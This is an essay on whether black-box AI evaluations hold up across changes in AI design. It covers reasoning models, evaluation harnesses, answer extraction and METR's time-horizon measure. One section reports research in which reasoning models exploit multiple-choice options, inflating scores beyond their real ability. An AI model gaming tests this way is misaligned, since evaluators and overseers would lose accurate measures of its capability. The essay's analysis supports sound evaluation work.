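# What the Shift to Reasoning Models Implies About Whether AI Evaluations Will Survive Larger Changes in AI

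## Black-box tests, reasoning models and the question of the next change

In a black-box evaluation, a tester gives an AI system a question or task and scores the response without looking at the system's internal workings. AI companies rely on such tests when they argue that a new system is safe to release. From September 2024, the leading developers moved to reasoning models, a new type of language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Testers kept using these tests through that change, but they had to rework how they ran them, how they interpreted the scores and what they asked of developers. This history is relevant to the harder question of whether such tests would still work on AI built on quite different principles.

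*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) defines black-box access as only the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. White-box access covers the system's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). Outside-the-box access covers the developer's documents, code, data and internal test results. The paper argues that auditors should have all three, but notes that audits of the most advanced systems had mostly relied on black-box access alone.

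### One task from prompt to score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, has become a common test of language models. In one problem from 2024, a whole number is "b-eautiful" if it has two digits in base *b* and those digits add up to its square root. In base 13, for example, 81 has the digits 6 and 3, and 6 + 3 = 9, the square root of 81. The solver must find the smallest base with more than ten such numbers.

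*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, includes this problem along with the prompt and scoring rule. The prompt consists of the problem and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a marked box. A program then finds the box in the model's response and checks whether its contents equal the correct answer, which *2024 AIME II Problem 14* (LIVE by Po-Shen Loh) gives as 211. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the DeepSeek team collected 64 responses to each AIME problem and reported the share that were right, a figure known as pass@1.

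This procedure gives full marks for 211 however the model got there. A solver with some number theory can show that the count depends on how many different primes divide *b* − 1 and that it takes four of them to get past ten. The smallest possible *b* − 1 is therefore 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, which makes *b* 211. Another solver could check the bases one by one, and a third might have seen the answer before.

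The harness is the program that sends out the problems, collects the responses and scores them. The AIME test involves only the model and this separate harness. Many newer tests add a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools, passes the results back to it and manages its steps, so that the model can work as an agent. In a programming test, the scaffold lets the model open files and run commands, while the harness sets the assignment and afterwards checks whether the repaired software works. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of model and scaffold together. However, Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", and many engineers use "harness" for both programs.

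### Five parts of an evaluation

It helps to split an evaluation into five parts, because a change in AI can break one of them and leave the others alone.

- Tasks are the problems or jobs themselves. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, they are real problem reports from popular Python projects.
- The interface is the form in which a task reaches the system and the answer comes back. Early language models could only continue a text, so testers put several solved examples in front of each question, as Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, recounts. With R1 this habit backfired. Guo and colleagues found that solved examples consistently lowered its performance, and they recommend stating the problem directly.
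- Scoring is the rule that turns a response into a result. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had foreseen. The rule counted this as a failure.
- Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a security test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. With a new scaffold the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt, and 100% with several.
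- Access is what the developer lets the tester use or see, which includes settings, time and staff as well as the model. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the original text.

The GPT-4 Turbo case also shows why elicitation matters in safety testing. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing may only mean that nobody has yet found the right way to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a system can do but never an upper one.

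The parts overlap. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most tests cap the number of tokens a model may use in one attempt. This token budget seems to be a technical setting of the interface, but it also becomes an elicitation problem if it is so low that the model runs out of tokens before it finishes.

### What changed with o1 and R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. Users had known for some time that a language model does better on hard problems if the prompt tells it to think step by step. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024), the company trained this habit into o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. On the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

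OpenAI described the training only in outline. DeepSeek's paper, from January 2025, gives the recipe. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests, and writes 16 separate attempts. A fixed rule rewards each attempt for a correct answer and for keeping its reasoning in the proper place. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

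*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its "advantage". Suppose that four of the 16 attempts are right, and count only correctness, as 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then shifts the weights to make the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much a single step can change the model. The model is given no examples of good reasoning to copy. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, it has no difference in correctness to learn from.

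Guo and colleagues applied this method directly to a model that had only had its basic training on text. Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Its responses grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its reasoning also mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. The released model, R1, went through further rounds of training to fix these problems and scored 79.8% on the same test.

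Both companies found that ability now depended on how much a model wrote, and so on inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with the time it spent on a problem. On the AIME, o1 scored 74% with one response per problem, 83% when the most common answer among 64 responses was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 responses. The same model therefore has at least three scores on the same exam, and someone has to choose which to report. DeepSeek saw a similar effect when it doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 training steps. Accuracy and response length both jumped.

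Reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens a model uses. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of 2025, compares Google's Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on and off. On one standard collection of tests, the model scored 71 with reasoning, using 160 million tokens, and 55 without it, using 7.4 million. But more tokens do not always mean more ability. In the same review, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 reach equal scores, though Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 used 81 million.

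The rule that rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in mathematics is nearly the same as the rule that scores the AIME. Both compare the final answer with the known one. Reasoning models came out of training on the sort of problem that black-box tests already handled best, and their gains were smaller where checking was slow or difficult. Guo and colleagues saw no large improvement in software engineering, because those tests took too long to run during training, and they say that how to reward tasks such as writing is an unsolved problem. This overlap between training and testing may be why the old tests suited the new models, and a different kind of AI might not have it.

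### What stayed the same

R1 started from an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and remained largely the same kind of model. DeepSeek had trained the base model to predict the next piece of text, using 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books. This stage, called pretraining, gives a language model its general knowledge, and may also be the source of much of R1's reasoning. Guo and colleagues note that the web pages contained a good deal of worked mathematics and code, and they think reinforcement learning picks out and improves solutions that the base model could already produce.

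The network's design did not change either. R1 is a transformer, like nearly all large language models since 2018, and it has the same number of weights as its predecessor (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for any one token). It still takes in text and produces text. Its weights stay fixed after release, so R1 does not learn from the problems that users or testers give it, and testers examine the same model that the public uses.

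The tests depended on these constants. GPT-4o and o1 could be given the same exam because both take a written question and produce a written answer. When the old tasks did fail, it was mostly because they had become too easy. OpenAI turned to the AIME because the best models did so well on MATH and GSM8K, two older sets of mathematics problems, that their scores no longer distinguished them.

### The question and three answers to it

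A test can still run after it has lost construct validity, which means it no longer measures what it should. The concept comes from psychology and goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it for AI as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the thing the test is meant to measure. In GSM8K that thing is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The links between ability, task and metric can each fail. The AIME, for instance, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct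 validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that this matters outside the field because policymakers are interested in the ability that a mathematics test is supposed to reveal, not in the score itself.

If AI changes more deeply than it did in 2024, for example to systems that keep learning after release or that do not reason in text, will testers still be able to run black-box evaluations on it? And will the results still mean what people take them to mean? People in this debate take three positions on what the move to reasoning models implies.

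The most defensible explanation for the tests' survival is that they depend so little on how a system works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, explains that a black-box audit does not examine a system's internals and so makes no assumptions about them. Any system that accepts a task and produces a result can take the test, whatever its design.

According to the shallow-change position, the tests survived because hardly anything they depend on changed. A reasoning model is still a pretrained transformer that reads and writes text, so tests built for such models were bound to work on it. On this view, their survival is weak evidence that they would work on systems without those features.

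Holders of the fragility position argue that the tests survived only because people rebuilt them, with new prompts, harder tasks, larger budgets and new negotiations over access. They can cite McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), who found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a score depends on the test's protocol as well as the model, and that a fixed token budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do.

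The shallow-change and fragility positions can both be true, though people sometimes present them as rivals. The step from GPT-4o to o1 may have been small compared with other changes in AI, and the tests may still have needed extensive repair to keep working after it. That combination would be the most worrying for anybody who hopes to use the same tests on a very different system. Some parts of an evaluation may also survive a change better than others. A set of tasks could remain usable even if the known ways of eliciting ability stopped working, or if testers lost the access they had come to expect.

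## The software that runs the tests: LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect

Published changelogs for test software show in some detail what reasoning models broke and how much work the repairs took. Those for LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect are especially useful. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, maintains LM Evaluation Harness, a common choice for testing models that anyone can download. It covers more than 60 benchmarks, according to EleutherAI's *LM Evaluation Harness*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, develops Inspect with Meridian Labs. The institute's *Inspect* guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations, including tests of agents.

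### Scoring by probability

EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* uses a simple example: "What is the capital of France?", with the options Berlin, Madrid, Paris and London. In the older way of scoring such a question, the model writes nothing at all. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the harness works from those numbers. It puts each option in turn after the question and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the option's tokens:

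score of an option = Σ log P(token | the question and the option's earlier tokens)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so each option's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would continue the question with exactly that option. Suppose a model gives the probabilities below, and its vocabulary splits "Madrid" into two tokens.

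| Option | Token probabilities | Score (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| London | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| Berlin | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Madrid | 0.02 for "Mad", then 0.90 for "rid" | −3.91 − 0.11 = −4.02 |

The harness takes Paris as the model's answer. In a common variant, the prompt labels the options A to D and the harness compares only the probabilities of the four letters.

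The method is fast and gives the same result each time. It also works on a model that has never learned to follow instructions, as NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation* notes. EleutherAI's *LM Base Class*, a guide for programmers, still advises preferring it "whenever possible".

Scoring each answer option by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens caused problems long before reasoning models. Each additional token can only lower the sum, so long options tend to lose, as EleutherAI explains. The harness therefore also reports a second score, which divides the sum by the option's length in bytes. But *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers.

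### What chat services had already ruled out

To score by probability, a tester has to submit an answer that the model did not write and get back the probability of each token in that answer. A chat service only takes in a conversation and returns a reply. EleutherAI's *API Model Backend* therefore limits log-probability tests, including the standard form of MMLU (a widely used set of 15,908 questions on 57 subjects), to the older "completion" type of interface. This limit applies to every model behind a chat service, whether or not it reasons, so testers already had to let such models write their answers and then search the text for a letter.

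Reasoning models caused a different problem, which is easiest to see in models without any such limit. Anyone can download Qwen3, a family of reasoning models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and read all of its probabilities. The older scoring still runs on Qwen3, but the harness takes the probabilities right after the question, before the model has reasoned, so the score measures how well the model answers without using its main ability.

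*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference on MMLU. Qwen3-32B, the largest Qwen3 model tested, scored 78.4% by log-probability and 82.1% when it reasoned first. A small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 53.0% and 64.8%, respectively. Chat services had made the log-probability score unavailable, whereas reasoning made it a poor guide to the model as people use it.

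### Finding the answer in the text

In the newer way of scoring, a model asked for the capital of France writes out its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its reply. The harness deletes everything up to the marker, extracts the answer from the rest and compares it with the correct one. Without the deletion, a simple search could pick up Berlin or London if the reasoning mentioned and rejected them before reaching Paris.

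LM Evaluation Harness gained this deletion step as a general option on 4 August 2025, almost eleven months after OpenAI announced o1. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) describe two new settings in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*. One lets the user specify the marker that ends the reasoning, and the other turns reasoning on for models where it is optional, such as Qwen's.

This small change to the program left room for mistakes. A user could turn reasoning on for a log-probability test, where the model has no opportunity to reason, or turn it on without naming the marker. For nine months, people could run these badly configured tests without seeing an error message. The May 2026 release made the harness reject such combinations, which "previously failed silently", according to the release notes (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026). The same release fixed a problem with stop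 sequences, which are pieces of text, typically a line break, at which a task tells the model to stop writing. A reasoning model may well produce a line break in the middle of its reasoning, and would then be stopped before it reached the answer.

Even with the reasoning out of the way, the harness still has to recognise the answer. Jo and colleagues ran five open reasoning models through LM Evaluation Harness with several extraction rules, each of which searches the text for a certain pattern. The results for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, varied enormously:

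| How the harness finds the answer | Score of Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| An exact phrase such as "The answer is" | 15.3% |
| An option letter in brackets | 47.2% |
| A wider range of phrases | 68.4% |
| The harness's own rule for MMLU-Pro | 72.1% |
| A second request to the model for its answer | 77.0% |

Models put their answers in boxes, bold type or mathematical notation, and sometimes wrote the text of an option ("Paris") instead of its letter. The choice of extraction rule also changed which model scored highest. On MMLU, the strictest rule put the smallest Qwen3 model ahead of the two larger ones, while a more generous rule put the middle one first. Chat models had already made extraction necessary, but long reasoning adds many more places where it can fail. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the responses did not finish reasoning within the 4,096-token limit, mostly because the model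 had begun to repeat itself. According to NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces*, the company's test software now counts such cases so that testers can tell unfinished answers from wrong ones.

The last row of the table shows the fix that Jo and colleagues propose. They send the question and the model's full reasoning back to the model in a second request, with reasoning switched off and the word "Answer:" added. For multiple-choice questions, they can then compare the probabilities of the options, which is the older scoring method applied after the model has reasoned. On MMLU, this ranked the three Qwen3 models in order of size. The researchers also read 300 responses on which the second request and the extraction rule gave different answers, and the answer from the second request matched their own reading far more often.

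This repair requires the full text of the reasoning, which some developers withhold, and a model that will answer without reasoning again. A different model can give the final answer. When a Google model with only about one billion weights did this, the MMLU score was 86.9%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B answered itself.

Using a model to judge free answers is riskier because the score can depend heavily on the judge. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B scored 3.1% when it judged its own answers and 93.9% when the small Llama model judged them.

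### When the options help too much

A harness may correctly extract the letter a model chose and still give a misleading score, because the options give information about the answer. In an algebra problem, for example, a model can test each option in the equation instead of solving it. A model that reasons at length has more opportunity to do this than one that answers at once.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested how much this matters with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared five set-ups:

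- the question alone, with a free written answer
- the question with its options
- the options alone, with the question removed
- the question first, and the options only after the model had reasoned
- a version in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options, and was sometimes the right answer

Any model that sees the options can guess, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right without options. If there are four options and it guesses at the remaining 40%, it will get a quarter of those right as well, for a total of 70%. If it actually scores 90% with options, then 20 percentage points are left to explain. Raman and colleagues call this remainder exploitation:

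*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT × (*k* − 1)/*k*

Here *A*_MC is the accuracy with options, *A*_FT the accuracy with free answers, and *k* the number of options. In the example, *E* = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

Before correcting for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion weights generally scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without. Reasoning models exploited the options more than other models did, though OpenAI's o3 had less room to gain from them because it got 77% right without options. An innocent explanation, that the model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

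Some of the gap may still come from grading. A program had to find and match the free answers, and Jo and colleagues' results show how many good answers such a program can miss. This objection does not apply to the test with the questions removed, because the model always chose a letter. Every reasoning model outscored every non-reasoning model on that test, and Qwen3-32B scored 13 points above chance. The reasoning models' average lead fell from 12.6 points to 5.3 when "No other option is correct" was among the choices, which suggests that much of their advantage came from recognising the right answer in the list.

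Test designers have often tried to solve the problem by adding more and better wrong options, as in MMLU-Pro, but Raman and colleagues found this insufficient. When they adjusted for the number of options, reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options alone than non-reasoning models gained from the options in the easier MMLU. The study's summary for ICML 2026, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to the mistake it made.

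In the study, multiple-choice tests remained a good guide to free-answer performance when a model did all of its reasoning before it saw the options, and Raman and colleagues recommend separating the reasoning from the choice of an option. But most reasoning models start to reason again as soon as the options appear, so the researchers could keep the two steps apart only with the Qwen3 models, which let users turn reasoning off.

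### Inspect's translation of reasoning settings

Many of the leading models of late 2026 have no such switch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning*, a page of Inspect's documentation from November 2026, mostly lists the reasoning settings each company's models accept. Inspect gives the tester seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", and translates them into whatever the provider supports. The table shows how they translate for four models.

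| Level the tester chooses | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | high |
| medium | medium | medium | high | high |
| high | high | high | high | high |
| max | max | high | max | high |
| no level chosen | medium | medium | high | no reasoning |

Effort settings are even less consistent than this table suggests. DeepSeek's service currently runs requests for low effort at high effort. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the level is a maximum, and they may skip reasoning entirely on easy questions. Requesting "none" produces an error with GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still reasons at its usual level. Defaults also change within a model family, from high effort in Claude Opus 5 to medium in Opus 5.5.

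Testers have also lost some controls. Temperature sets how much chance affects a model's choice of the next token, and testers often set it to zero to make results repeatable. GPT-6 Astra rejects any temperature setting and any request for the log-probabilities of its output. Inspect drops both settings, shows a warning and continues with the test. The cause here is reasoning rather than the chat interface, since GPT-5.5 rejects the same settings while it reasons at its default level but accepts them once the tester turns reasoning off.

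Inspect added an explicit limit on reasoning tokens in version 0.3.71, when only Claude 3.7 Sonnet supported it, according to a copy of the change log kept by the software-security company Safety CLI. The limit let testers specify the amount of reasoning in tokens. For Claude models up to version 4.5, Inspect still converts the effort settings "medium" and "high" into limits of 10,000 and 16,000 tokens. But Anthropic and Google have already deprecated such limits, and from Claude 4.7 on, a test that sets one stops with an error. Testers can still cap the total number of tokens in an attempt, though that cap also has large effects on scores. The "high" setting on one company's model has no fixed relation to "high" on another's.

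Inspect's maintainers are still making repairs of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases between 6 and 31 October. One fix corrected the token counts for OpenAI's reasoning models, which were too high because Inspect had counted some of the reasoning twice. Most of the other entries have nothing to do with reasoning. For instance, a change to the order of text and images in some prompts came with a warning that "baselines may shift on rerun". Test software would therefore need constant upkeep even without reasoning models.

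### Small repairs and changed measurements

The small amount of work the repairs took supports the view that the tests are robust. EleutherAI added two settings and some checks, and nobody had to rewrite the questions. A user of LM Evaluation Harness can switch the France question from the older scoring to the newer one by adding a few letters to the task's name.

Another reason the repairs were small is that reasoning models write both their reasoning and their answer as text, with a marker where the reasoning ends. A harness can delete the reasoning and search the rest for the answer. The deletion would be unnecessary for a system without readable reasoning, and the search would be useless for a system that did not answer in text. In this respect, the history of the two harnesses fits the shallow-change position at least as well as the robust one.

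The best evidence for the fragility position is that the meaning of the scores has changed even though the software still runs. A tester who runs the same Inspect command on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 without choosing an effort level compares one model at high effort with the other at medium. If the newer model scores lower, its lower default effort may be the reason. A multiple-choice test that once measured mostly knowledge may now also measure skill at working backwards from the options.

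EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* advises users to check the scoring method and the extraction rule if a result is very different from what they expected. That check would catch Qwen3-32B's score of 3.3% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, which came from one of the harness's own rules, when another prompt and rule gave 93.5%. It would probably not catch an error of five points. Testers can compare a familiar kind of model with earlier scores and published results. They would have much less to compare with for the first system of a new kind, so even a badly wrong score might look plausible.

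## METR's tests of o1 and its measure of task length

METR faced this problem with o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much technical work AI agents can do on their own. Its usual scaffold dated from the period of chat models such as GPT-4, and o1-preview, a new kind of model, had unremarkable scores at first.

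### The first scores for o1-preview and o1

METR reported that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had tested before, "though we could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". Its staff had seen strong reasoning and planning in the models' output, and a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, but METR had access for about ten days, which was too short to fix them.

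METR reported its results for the full o1 in human working time. On a suite of 77 tasks, o1 with METR's standard agent scaffold scored at about one hour of human work, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a scaffold tailored to o1, it scored at about two hours. If METR had used only the standard scaffold, it would have concluded that OpenAI's new reasoning model was no better as an agent than a chat model from the same year.

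*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), METR's main paper on task length, reports that METR ran o1 with a scaffold called Triframe instead of its standard one because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and reacting to their output. With the standard scaffold, the model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Triframe adds several steps before each command is run. The model writes a plan, then three possible commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It rates each of the six twice, from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. The tasks, tools and scoring were the same as for the other models.

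METR spent two to three engineer-weeks trying to improve o1's performance. It spent about as long on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so chat models could need this work too. It spent only roughly one workday on DeepSeek-R1 and warned that a better scaffold might improve the model's performance a lot. METR also allowed R1 eight million tokens per run, compared with two million for most of the other Chinese models in the same round of tests. The UK AI Security Institute has since run controlled experiments on the effect of token budgets.

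To find out what had changed, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by the o1 agent. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that did not work, and o1 failed twice for that reason. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting an answer without checking it, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The second difference may be because o1 solved the easier tasks and failed on harder ones, or it may be a quirk of the model.

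### How METR converts success rates into hours

METR calls its measure the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

METR first needs to know how long each task takes people. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from one second to 30 hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of them, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person succeeds in 30 minutes and another in 120, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. METR estimated the time for tasks with no usable attempts.

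The AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *P* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *b* determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *P* is 1/2, which is why *h* is called the 50% time horizon. METR fits *h* and *b* to the agent's successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

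Suppose that an agent solves 75% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 25% of those that take four hours. The formula is easier to use in a rearranged form:

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b*(log *h* − log *t*)

The left side is log 3, or about 1.10, for the short tasks and about −1.10 for the long ones. These values are equally far from zero, so log *h* must lie halfway between log 15 and log 240. That makes *h* equal to √(15 × 240), or 60 minutes. The difference between the two values, 2.20, must equal *b* times the logarithm of 240/15, which is 2.77, so *b* is about 0.79. The fitted curve then predicts how this agent would do on tasks of any other length, such as four of METR's own:

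| Task | Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Find a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 96% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 82% |
| Work out from examples how to convert data between formats, and write a program for it | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 16% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 10 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

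The figure measures task length by how long the work takes people, though it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

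Nothing in the formula refers to how the AI system works. METR has used it for every model from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the reasoning models, which is good evidence for the robust position. GPT-2 is a partial exception. It couldn't take in enough text to run in METR's scaffold, so METR gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks, based on a judgment about what it could do rather than a test. That was reasonable, because the far more capable GPT-3 scored zero on them when tested.

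### The trend before and after reasoning models

Reasoning models appear on METR's original scale as a steep rise, with no gap or change of unit:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

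o1's time horizon of 39 minutes is far below the two hours METR had found in its earlier test with 77 tasks. The length of a time horizon depends heavily on the tasks in the suite, so METR is more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's figure.

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days). But o3 was clearly above that trend, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. They thought the cause might be reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for the outcome of a long series of actions, which closely resembles the training that produced the reasoning models. This training could keep growth fast, or it could provide a one-time boost that fades once developers have made the easy improvements. The apparent change could also have been noise, since there were so few models to compare.

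Later data made it less likely that the faster growth was noise. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to the suite and removed flawed ones. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that this revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and raised Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to 5 hours and 20 minutes. Another post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets.

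No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time was then about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year, and GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Running out of long tasks

METR has had to replace many of the tasks it uses to measure models. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), it noted that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less, and that it had to build much longer ones. On 8 May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Some users of the data have treated 16 hours as a cut-off. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economic study of AI coding agents, excludes every model with a 50% horizon above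 16 hours from its trend fit.

To locate a 50% horizon well, METR needs many tasks that the agent solves about half the time. If an agent solves most of even the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond the length of any task in the set, and the exact crossing point depends on a handful of results. With the slope from the earlier example, *b* = 0.79, the formula gives a horizon of about 23 hours for an agent that solves 70% of the eight-hour tasks and about 46 hours for one that solves 80%. If there were 20 such tasks, two more successes would double the estimate.

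METR's suite was in about this position. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, reports that the suite had 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. The author doubted that colleagues would manage to write new tasks of the same kind that were long enough to keep up with the models.

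Long tasks are expensive mainly because of the human labor they require. METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, so 20 tasks of that length would need 3,200 hours, more than METR spent on timing people for its entire original suite. Long, realistic projects are also harder to mark automatically because success is less clearly defined.

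METR published its update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities they test as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

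Every task in METR's original suite had a result that a program could check, like the problems developers use to train reasoning models. The rising curve therefore gave little information about work that depends on judgment. Adding longer tasks of the same kind would have increased the longest task length the suite could measure, but would not have added much information about such work.

### How far to trust the hours

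Two reanalyses from late 2026 examine whether human time is a suitable unit for the time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test the formula's assumption that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, the same for all models, and fitted its shape to the data.

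Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range, roughly as METR had assumed. But the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on new tasks better than METR's method did on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. It changed the estimates most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original margins of error.

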